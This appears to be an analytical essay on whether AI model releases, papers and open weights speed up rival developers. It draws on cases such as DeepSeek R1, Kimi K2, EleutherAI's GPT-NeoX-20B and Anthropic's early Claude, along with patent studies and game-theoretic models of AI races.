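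Reproducing the reinforcement learning itself took longer. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from the same Qwen 32B model as DeepSeek. Their first attempt with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, reached only 30 percent on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47 percent. They concluded that DeepSeek had left out important details. After several changes to the algorithm, they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published the paper, code and data in March 2025, about eight weeks after the R1 paper. Those eight weeks are the lag between the two papers, not the time that DeepSeek's release saved, but the team did start from DeepSeek's algorithm and use its result as a target.

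There is less evidence that R1 helped the leading developers. Google had already released a reasoning model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, five weeks after R1, so it had probably done most of the work by January. R1 may have had more effect on later models or on decisions about spending.

R1 also wasn't immediately useful for everything. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This is an exaggeration, since the search company Perplexity offered R1 to its customers within weeks, but a model may match its rivals on mathematics tests long before it matches their commercial value.

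The publicity around DeepSeek seems to have drawn new developers into the field. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that some Chinese companies began building their own base models only after DeepSeek's success. He said many of them came close to the best open-weight models in about six months. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its closed-model policy, according to Epoch AI. One release may therefore lead to others, which could make its total effect larger than the direct help it gives.

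### Reuse of released designs and weights

Technical reports sometimes show what one developer took from another. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a design similar to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, six and a half months after DeepSeek published V3.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width of the network | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
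| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot also adopted V3's form of attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Moonshot increased the number of experts because it found in its own experiments that this improved quality, and it halved the number of attention heads to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Engineers could adapt software that already ran V3, which made K2 easier to deploy.

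This is strong evidence that V3 influenced K2, but we can't tell from it how many months Moonshot saved. Moonshot used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and trained K2 from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it still had to perform all of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the final run. V3's design probably saved Moonshot a good deal of experimenting, but a capable team could have used a somewhat worse design and finished at about the same time.

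Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5 in February 2026, adopting a technique DeepSeek had published in September 2025. With this technique, the model compares each token with only a selected part of the earlier text. The gap of less than five months suggests that large developers can use a rival's published improvement in their next major model.

Starting from released weights saves much more compute. In June 2025, Moonshot released Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion more tokens. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so Moonshot used less than 1 percent as many. But Moonshot didn't start from another developer's weights for its flagship K2, which it released a month later.

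These examples mostly involve developers that publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be using DeepSeek's techniques too, but they disclose too little for anyone to check. Epoch AI points out that developers with a lot of compute can copy those with less, particularly if those with less publish their models. Known cases of reuse may therefore understate how much open releases help the leading developers.

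### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack that AISI calls "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was the second model to do so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

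Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with restricted access, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had at most about three weeks to learn from the announcement. That is too short to plan and train a large model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run alone. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before the announcement, which therefore probably did almost nothing to speed it up.

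A similar coincidence had occurred in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, so neither company could have used the other's release. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed comparably to both models on its short cyber tasks, so they were also close to each other on those tasks. The two pairs of models are good evidence that leading developers often reach similar capabilities in parallel.

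The dates don't show that releases in general have no effect on the leaders. Both companies had studied each other's earlier models for years, hired from the same group of researchers and used the kind of reinforcement learning that o1 had made prominent. If everyone had kept these earlier results secret, one company might have been far ahead of the other by April. The dates also can't rule out that rumors played a role or that OpenAI brought its release forward.

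We also can't draw conclusions from them about developers further behind. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own. They had first seen this ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They don't claim the two models are equal across all cyber tasks, and Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, had much more time than OpenAI to respond to the news about Mythos Preview.

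### Why a lag doesn't identify its cause

The same lag can result from very different amounts of help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical paper on agreements to slow AI development, models a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month.

The paper lets the speed of research change over time, but a version with constant speeds is enough here. Measure the gap in months of the leader's progress. Let s be the speed of the follower's own research as a share of the leader's, and let δ be the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap stops changing when the follower moves as fast as the leader, or s + δ × lag = 1. This gives

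lag = (1 − s) / δ.

Each row of the following table, with invented values, gives a steady lag of four months.

| Own research (s) | Gap closed by diffusion each month (δ) | Lag one year after diffusion stops | Time to catch up if the leader stops instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 16 months | never quite |
| 60% | 10% | 8.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 80% | 5% | 6.4 months | 4.5 months |

An outsider who sees only the four-month gap can't tell which row is right. In the top row, the follower depends completely on the leader, and cutting off diffusion would leave it 16 months behind after a year. In the bottom row, it would fall only 2.4 months further behind. Stopping releases would reduce diffusion but not end it, because staff would still change jobs and rumors would still spread.

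The last column shows why a lag is also a poor forecast. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's chips, its staff and how much help it continues to get.

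The share of catch-up due to releases is unlikely to be close to zero or to 100%. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't be relying on copying alone. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so it would be surprising if the two companies stayed within months of the frontier without a lot of help from others' results. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold difference in compute, perhaps several-fold, and that copying published methods favors smaller developers less than one might expect because every developer can do it.

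### Evidence from patents

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of disclosure by comparing similar developers, only some of whom get the information. Nobody has done this for frontier AI models. Economists have come closer with patents, because changes in law and access gave some inventors information earlier than others.

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) studies libraries that kept copies of US patents before the internet made them easy to read. The patent office opened many new ones after 1975, and the paper compares patenting near them with patenting in similar areas that had other federal document libraries. Local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent after a patent library opened. Inventors also drew more on ideas from distant places, which suggests that the documents themselves mattered. The advantage disappeared once patents were online.

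If an increase of 8 to 20 percent in patents meant that research went that much faster, a year's work would take about 10 to 11 months. This is only a rough illustration, since patent counts don't measure speed. The library effect also came from access to a huge collection of documents, so a single new paper should normally have a much smaller effect.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studied a US law passed in 1999 that required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, about two years sooner than before. European patents for the same inventions already followed an 18-month rule, so they served as a comparison. After the change, later inventors cited the US patents more often and sooner. Companies in fields where patents had previously stayed secret for longer also increased their research spending. A delay one standard deviation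 longer before the change was associated with about 4 percent more spending.

That result suggests disclosure can raise rivals' investment, contrary to the theoretical model in which laboratories that publish everything do less research. The researchers also found less overlap between very similar patents and more between distantly related ones, so early publication seems to have helped inventors avoid duplicating each other's work. An AI developer that publishes might likewise steer some rivals toward different projects while speeding up others.

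Gross (2023) studied the opposite policy, secrecy, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. During the Second World War, the US government imposed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared heavily affected technologies with others. Secrecy kept the inventions from public view, reduced the number of later inventions that built on them and pushed companies' patenting toward other fields. This shift lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the orders had been lifted.

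These studies support the general claim that disclosure speeds up later work, but their estimates can't be applied directly to AI. A patent discloses how an invention works but lets its owner stop competitors from using it. A developer that releases weights under a permissive license gives up most of that control, so the effect on rivals could be larger. The wartime orders also prevented inventors from selling or discussing their inventions, whereas an AI company can keep its methods secret and still sell access to its model.

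The patent studies also cover longer periods, following inventors over years, while an AI developer may have a rival's improvement in its next model within five months. Publishing a patent a year later might barely affect an industry with long product cycles, but a year is longer than every current lag in the table of open-weight models. The library effect is perhaps the most useful comparison. An extra library helped while patents were hard to obtain but stopped helping once everyone could read them online. Similarly, an open-weight release probably adds little when rivals can already download something almost as good.

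## Is speeding up other developers harmful?

A speed-up can do good, for example by getting a useful model to hospitals a year earlier. People who think speed-ups are harmful mostly worry about much more advanced AI, which developers may not know how to control. They fear that it will arrive before anyone is ready, or that close competition will push developers to skip precautions. Others reply that openness lets more people find problems, or that faster progress now will make later progress less abrupt.

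### Why the short-term effects look mostly good

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many of these arguments in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought this would spread existing techniques to more people, because a program costs almost nothing to share once it is written. He expected the effect to be small, since developers already published so much.

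He then asked whether faster AI was desirable, and thought it probably was in the short term. For example, road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and AI could make cars safer. He also considered weapons, surveillance and job losses, but thought that each might have comparable benefits, or that economic growth would outweigh the damage. He based this largely on how earlier technologies had turned out, so his argument applies less well to models that can break into computer networks.

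### A general rule of openness and one developer's choice

Bostrom distinguished a rule that pushes every developer toward openness from one developer's decision to publish more. Under a general rule, competitors could copy any new idea, so companies would earn less from their research and might do less of it. They would still have some incentive to do research, because it helps them understand other people's work, gives them a head start while rivals copy their ideas, and lets them sell something that goes with the free idea, such as technical support. A general rule would also reduce duplicated work. Bostrom concluded that such a rule could speed up progress or slow it down.

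When only one developer becomes more open, other companies can still profit from keeping their own ideas secret. This keeps the benefits of sharing and avoids most of the harm to incentives, so it is more likely to speed up progress. Bostrom noted one exception, an economic model in which free innovations displace more commercial research than they add. He thought a speed-up was most plausible for theory and better methods, and less so for a product that competes directly with commercial ones. By this reasoning, publishing a paper like the Chinchilla one speeds up the field more reliably than releasing the weights of a model that customers can use instead of paid ones.

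### Why a closer race may be dangerous

Bostrom was more worried about the long term. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem, which is how to design advanced AI that does what its designers intend. Safety researchers probably publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help everyone else.

He gave more weight to how close competitors would be to one another, because he expected openness to change the overall speed of development only modestly. If all developers have the same algorithms, only their chips and data set them apart. Suppose a leader needs six more months to add and test safety measures after its AI is otherwise finished. A leader a year ahead can take the six months, but one only three months ahead would lose its lead, possibly to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if the safe version of an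 AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

Bostrom thought openness might do less harm early on. If advanced AI was still far off, anything a developer published would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive later. But a developer that keeps this option can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of sharing it was a main reason to favor openness. The case for early openness is also weaker now that rivals match leading models within months, since a method published today may still give them an advantage when the risks become serious.

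Whether speeding up other developers is harmful depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today and expect advanced AI to extend lives have a strong reason to want it soon. People who give future generations equal weight have more reason to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe, even if that delays advanced AI.

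### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chances.
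- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is its enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs the same.

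If everyone's capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. When the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team prefers to lose if s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent.

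The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | e | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Cutting safety makes a team's own victory more dangerous, and a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether the cut is likely to decide the race. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take more risks, but they seldom win if skill matters a lot. When teams know everyone's capabilities, even two very capable teams take risks if they are closely matched. In the last row, unlike in the others, teams are safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing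 only their own, because enmity is low and skill matters less.

Information in this model means knowing how capable the teams are, which developers reveal when they publish benchmark scores. Releasing code or weights may also raise the followers' capabilities and so reduce Δ.

The results depend on strong assumptions: the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, all teams have the same enmity, and they can't agree to be careful together. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed the first two. They noted that leading laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, which the original model doesn't predict. In their version, luck also affects who wins. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a team too little to be worth the risk, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. As skill and effort become more decisive, the race is at first most dangerous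 when information is private, and public information becomes more dangerous only when skill and effort are highly decisive.

They also let the losing teams contribute to the risk. This makes lagging teams more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose. But each team bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, and this effect is stronger, so the total risk goes up.

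AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether AI is an arms race, because going fast may be a bad choice even for a selfish developer. If a disaster would also ruin the winner, developers that understood this would slow down, but those that underestimate the danger may still race.

The percentages in these models are only illustrations, since nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. The models give good reason to think that a narrow lead can be dangerous, but they don't show that every disclosure makes a disaster more likely.

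### Arguments for openness

Wider access lets outsiders study how to make models safe, a reason EleutherAI gave for its releases. Outsiders can also use it to make models more capable, so it isn't obvious that access helps safety more than capability. Bostrom gave two reasons why it might. Outside criticism is especially useful for safety, because developers get less clear feedback on safety than on capability and so can fool themselves about it more easily. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than a company's own staff do. The second reason is reversed for an unusually careful developer, whose staff may care more than outsiders do, but Bostrom warned that most groups will think they are unusually careful.

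Openness about plans and capabilities also helps governments and the public prepare. A developer can publish its safety methods, goals and test results without releasing code or weights. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good unless it also revealed too much other information. Some of these disclosures will still help rivals, since detailed internal results, for example, could show them which line of research is working.

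Another argument is that openness prevents a small group from controlling advanced AI. Elon Musk made this argument when he helped found OpenAI in 2015, saying that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defense against misuse. Bostrom agreed that a closer race would make a monopoly less likely, but doubted that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check. The systems might all share a flaw, especially if their developers used the same code. Some technologies may also favor attackers so strongly that having more owners makes a catastrophe more likely.

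Openness can also change who is likely to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building an AI requires three new ideas and that a researcher working alone has a 10 percent chance of finding each. The researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of finding all three. A team of ten such researchers has a 65 percent chance of finding each idea and a 28 percent chance of finding all three, so it is about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others publish the first two ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

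This example, which follows a simple model in Bostrom's paper, shows how openness can help a small group win. If developers are short of chips rather than ideas, openness instead favors the companies and governments that can buy the most chips. So publishing algorithms doesn't necessarily spread power widely. Releasing weights probably spreads it more, because training is so expensive today.

### Does secrecy weaken those who practise it?

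In his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that open societies develop better technology than secretive ones. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepted that openness also strengthens adversaries, but thought the benefits were larger.

He argues that secrecy keeps out experts who could point out mistakes. People inside a secret project then settle technical disputes by politics, and can hide waste and corruption. The damage builds up over time and spreads to later projects. A normally open society can benefit from secrecy for a short time, because its researchers still have the habits they learned in the open. He could therefore count the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a temporary success.

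Kantrowitz gave few examples, and some evidence points the other way. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades, yet it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method for breaking ciphers, years before it appeared in published research. Private companies also routinely develop products in secret without becoming dysfunctional. The harm from secrecy may stay steady rather than keep growing, and may sometimes be worth accepting.

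His definition also covers much less than a full release. Lawmakers may need to know what a model can do and how its developer tests it, but they rarely need the weights. His essay therefore supports outside scrutiny more than it supports giving rivals everything they need to copy a model.

### Can faster progress now make later progress more gradual?

In 2023, OpenAI and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano each argued that some progress now could reduce sudden progress later. Both worried about an "overhang", a stock of unused improvements that developers could exploit quickly. For example, if developers stopped working on advanced AI for ten years while chips kept improving, they might be able to build it almost at once when they resumed, on cheap and widely available hardware.

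OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing successively more powerful systems would give people time to adapt and write regulations. According to passages quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong forum discussion, many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early arrival to leave a smaller overhang of computing power and make coordination easier. OpenAI also acknowledged that releases might one day do more harm than good, for example by accelerating an unsafe race, and said it would then change its plans.

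Christiano argued more narrowly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that researchers should share what they learned about language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools. Companies were spending billions on bigger models and, he feared, far less on agents. He reasoned that if they neglected agents for years, a small investment could later produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Improving agents sooner would bring some of those gains forward and leave less room for a jump later.

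His guess was that bringing AI forward by one day in this way would give back half a day later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought that a day of safety research would be about twice as valuable once AI was very powerful. If g is the fraction of a day that comes back and v is the relative value of a later day, the net gain is

g × v − 1.

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. If 0.9 days are recovered later, the net gain is worth 0.8 of a present day, and if none are, the whole day is lost. Christiano thought later days might be worth more than twice as much as present days for policy work, but he still discouraged people from deliberately accelerating agents.

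He pointed out that speeding up everything by one day makes AI arrive a day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset it. The argument works only for neglected areas, where later investment would otherwise grow quickly. Developers have since invested heavily in agents, so speeding up work on them today is probably offset less by slower progress later. Christiano thought that building GPT-4 in 2012 would have reduced the risk, but that by 2023 further general acceleration was already harmful on balance, because society was using the time to prepare.

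His case for sharing test results relies less on the overhang. He guessed that the benefits of understanding AI's capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, because accurate information would help governments and developers take precautions. He also doubted that such information gave rivals many ideas they wouldn't soon have had themselves. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

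In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader agreed with sharing test results but not with his optimism about agents. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could understand and check, while the reader expected developers to train them directly on complicated tasks, which would make them harder to check. The reasoning models that followed partly supported both predictions, since developers trained them with reinforcement learning but they still wrote out their reasoning. Another reader thought the main question was what people would have built anyway. Testing a dangerous agent in a controlled setting does little extra harm if someone was about to build it, but building one that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify.

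The writer Scott Alexander criticized OpenAI's plan in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He noted that a company wanting society to adapt gradually would wait between releases. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He thought that spending time now to gain time later made sense only if three things were true:

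- The developer really does gain time later, for instance by building up a lead and keeping it.
- A little time later is worth a lot of time now.
- Companies and governments use the extra time well.

Alexander doubted all three. Competitors had caught up with OpenAI's earlier models, safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study, and a company with a lead might use it to sell products instead of improving safety. He exaggerated how quickly rivals caught up, since Meta took two years to match GPT-3, but he was right that OpenAI's lead didn't last.

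Readers on LessWrong raised other objections. One thought that ChatGPT had intensified the race and made coordination harder. Another pointed out that Altman was raising money to make more AI chips, which would increase the computing power that OpenAI said it was worried about. If AGI arrived before developers had used most of the available chips, the overhang would be large.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow transition would give rivals time to catch up, leaving many developers with comparable systems. They favored slow transitions because these leave more time for safety work, and were unsure whether having many developers was good overall. So even if faster progress now makes later progress smoother, it may reduce the leader's ability to pause.

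OpenAI continued to favor gradual releases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later described withholding GPT-2 as "outsized caution" caused by expecting a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been gradual. They disagree about pace, because a developer can release models gradually and still wait months between releases.

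### Why it matters which developer gets the help

A release can reduce the leader's advantage without changing the date of the most advanced model. The table uses invented dates for reaching a dangerous level of capability, and Bostrom's example of a leader that needs six more months for safety work.

| What the release does | Leader arrives, month | Second developer arrives, month | Lead, months | Can the leader pause for six months and stay ahead? |
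|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 36 | 12 | Yes |
| Helps only the second developer | 24 | 28 | 4 | No |
| Helps both equally | 20 | 32 | 12 | Yes |
| Helps only the leader | 20 | 36 | 16 | Yes |
| Helps only a distant third | 24 | 36 | 12 | Yes |

A release that helps only the second developer doesn't make the dangerous capability arrive sooner, but the leader loses the chance to pause safely. If the release helps only the leader, the lead grows, but everyone else has four fewer months to prepare. People who worry mainly about preparation time will prefer that it help the second developer, while those who worry mainly about a close race will prefer that it help the leader. Helping a distant third developer doesn't change when either of the first two reaches the capability, although the third could become a serious competitor later and make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

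Releasing a model's weights mostly helps developers who are behind, so it probably narrows the lead more than it advances the frontier. News of a surprising success or a more efficient training method can also advance the frontier.

A narrower lead is less harmful if the leader wouldn't have used its advantage for safety. If the second developer is more careful than the leader, helping it catch up might reduce the risk. But outsiders can't easily judge either of these things, and Bostrom's warning about developers' flattering views of themselves also applies.

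Releases also affect how much developers have to gain by racing. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* argues that open models may weaken the incentive. If a free model is worth $8 a day to a customer and a better closed one is worth $10, the closed model's developer can charge at most $2 a day. Without the free model, it could charge up to $10. This reduces the incentive to train a slightly better model, but it could encourage developers to aim for a much larger improvement. Governments may also care more about military advantage than about sales. And a follower that gets close to the frontier with the help of free models may decide that the race is now worth joining.

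*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if rivals can steal the winner's weights, winning the race is less valuable and losing is less damaging, so countries have less reason to race. Better security could therefore intensify the race while also protecting the leader's ability to pause. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader would use that ability.

### Positions in 2026

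In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, according to Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). Supporters argue that bad actors will get such models anyway, so everyone else should have them for defense. This argument assumes bad actors could soon get a similar model without the release.

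Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and made what Alexander calls an ambiguous statement about open-weight models. Some members of the Trump administration were hostile to open weights because of competition with China, but hadn't explicitly asked for a full ban. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China may object to a release that helps Chinese developers even if they don't object to faster AI progress in general.

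Many of the participants also have financial interests. Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides was hiding the real difficulties. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed these models with Senator Mark Warner in Washington. Zvi reported in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that Warner said afterward that America needed to win the AI race, but not with "no guardrails at all".

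Some proposals made in 2026 for a joint slowdown would make a narrow lead less dangerous, because the leader could pause without being overtaken. But each additional developer near the frontier makes such an agreement harder to reach, and a single developer that refuses to join could restart the race.

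## What reasons have developers given for releasing or withholding?

Developers usually explain release decisions in terms of misuse, safety or commercial advantage. Few have discussed in detail whether a release would speed up other developers. EleutherAI considered this and published its models because it thought they would help frontier developers very little. Anthropic kept the first version of Claude private in 2022 because it feared starting a race.

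### EleutherAI's case for releasing

In a 2021 essay, EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed how simple such a model was to build, and "the only secret was that it was possible." Any group with enough money could now build one, so withholding a copy would mainly affect researchers who couldn't afford to train their own. EleutherAI especially wanted safety researchers to have the weights, because they can't study a model's inner workings through an API.

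Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, made the argument more precise when EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model. They accepted that the release might speed up work on more capable models, but expected the effect to be small for two reasons:

1. The organizations working hardest on capabilities already had more powerful models.
2. The most important thing to know was that scaling up language models worked. Many groups had since built their own, so the details of how to do it mattered much less.

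The first reason holds up well for the weights. GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th-largest dense language model at the time, and it scored below the largest GPT-3 on most language tests. The table gives some of the results. Its GPT-3 sizes are estimates because OpenAI hadn't confirmed the sizes of the versions it sold.

| Test | GPT-3, about 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters |
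|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 69.3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 64.9% | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 33.4% | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 19.6% | 25.9% | 40.9% |

EleutherAI's training data was more useful to large companies. Meta used its dataset, the Pile, and AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1, a model about as large as GPT-3, on it. EleutherAI's models also did better at arithmetic than the GPT-3 models, and Black and colleagues suspected this was because the Pile contained many equations. Even a leading developer could have learned from that result.

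The second reason is only partly right. EleutherAI found GPT-3's methods fairly easy to reproduce because other developers had published so much. It took the batch size from GPT-3, chose a learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models, and built its software on Nvidia's and Microsoft's tools. If all of this had been secret, EleutherAI would still have known that scaling worked, but it would have had a much harder time scaling up a model itself.

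Black and colleagues' model worked with copied settings, even though they thought these were almost certainly not the best ones for it, since they had changed the design and the data.

The main text of their paper gives the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is probably a misprint large enough to matter. The rate was meant to fall between those of two GPT-3 models, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the appendix gives a value that does, 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. A team that copied the number from the main text would have trained its model at a tenth of the intended rate unless someone noticed the mistake.

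### Did the GPT-3 paper do 99 percent of the damage?

EleutherAI didn't calculate the figure of 99 percent, and some of its evidence counts against it. The essay lists six examples to show that well-funded groups were acquiring such models, but Nvidia and Microsoft had announced two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, before the GPT-3 paper came out. These two models suggest that withholding one more copy wouldn't stop large companies, but also that these companies would have kept scaling up without GPT-3.

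The essay also argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could. The volunteers never built one, and outsiders waited two years for comparable weights. For people who couldn't train a large model themselves, most of the effect came when someone released one. The 99 percent claim is much more believable for companies that could pay for their own training runs.

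EleutherAI said it wouldn't release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. According to one participant, some members wanted to stop at 20 billion parameters to avoid adding to a race. Black and colleagues warned that their argument depended on the circumstances of this release.

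EleutherAI's reasoning implies that withholding the weights of an unprecedented model would do little to slow rivals once they knew that it worked. To slow them, EleutherAI would also have to keep the result secret. In its essay, it said only that it would not release such a model, which makes sense as a precaution against what the model might do but would do little to prevent a race between developers.

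The argument is also harder to use today. Moonshot couldn't have said that every leading developer already had something better than Kimi K3, which trailed only two US models at its launch. A laboratory releasing a 20-billion-parameter model with ordinary capabilities could still make EleutherAI's argument.

### Why Anthropic held back the first Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. The company also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, even when it kept the methods secret. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

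Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, and that releasing it could have made a company of about 50 people rich and famous. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

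Amodei has an interest in presenting his company as responsible, and he was speaking more than three years later. But his account fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023, and the disadvantage he describes is plausible, since OpenAI became famous after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

If Anthropic had released Claude in July 2022, the public would have seen a capable chatbot about four or five months before ChatGPT. The release could have brought forward the rush that followed ChatGPT by roughly that long at most. The effect may have been smaller, since ChatGPT became popular partly because it was free and easy to use, and Anthropic might have sold Claude only to businesses.

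Anthropic's restraint also hid its models' abilities from the public more than from rivals. In the same interview, Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* claimed that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do. The reader saw about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

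The reader presented this as speculation. If it is true, a private demonstration was enough to start the race that Anthropic wanted to avoid. Withholding Claude could still have helped by limiting publicity.

Anthropic's publishing policy also had a large exception. It kept publishing methods for making models more helpful and better behaved, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. *Core views on AI safety* acknowledges that such methods are often commercially valuable. A rival could use them to build a better product, so some of Anthropic's safety research probably sped up other developers.

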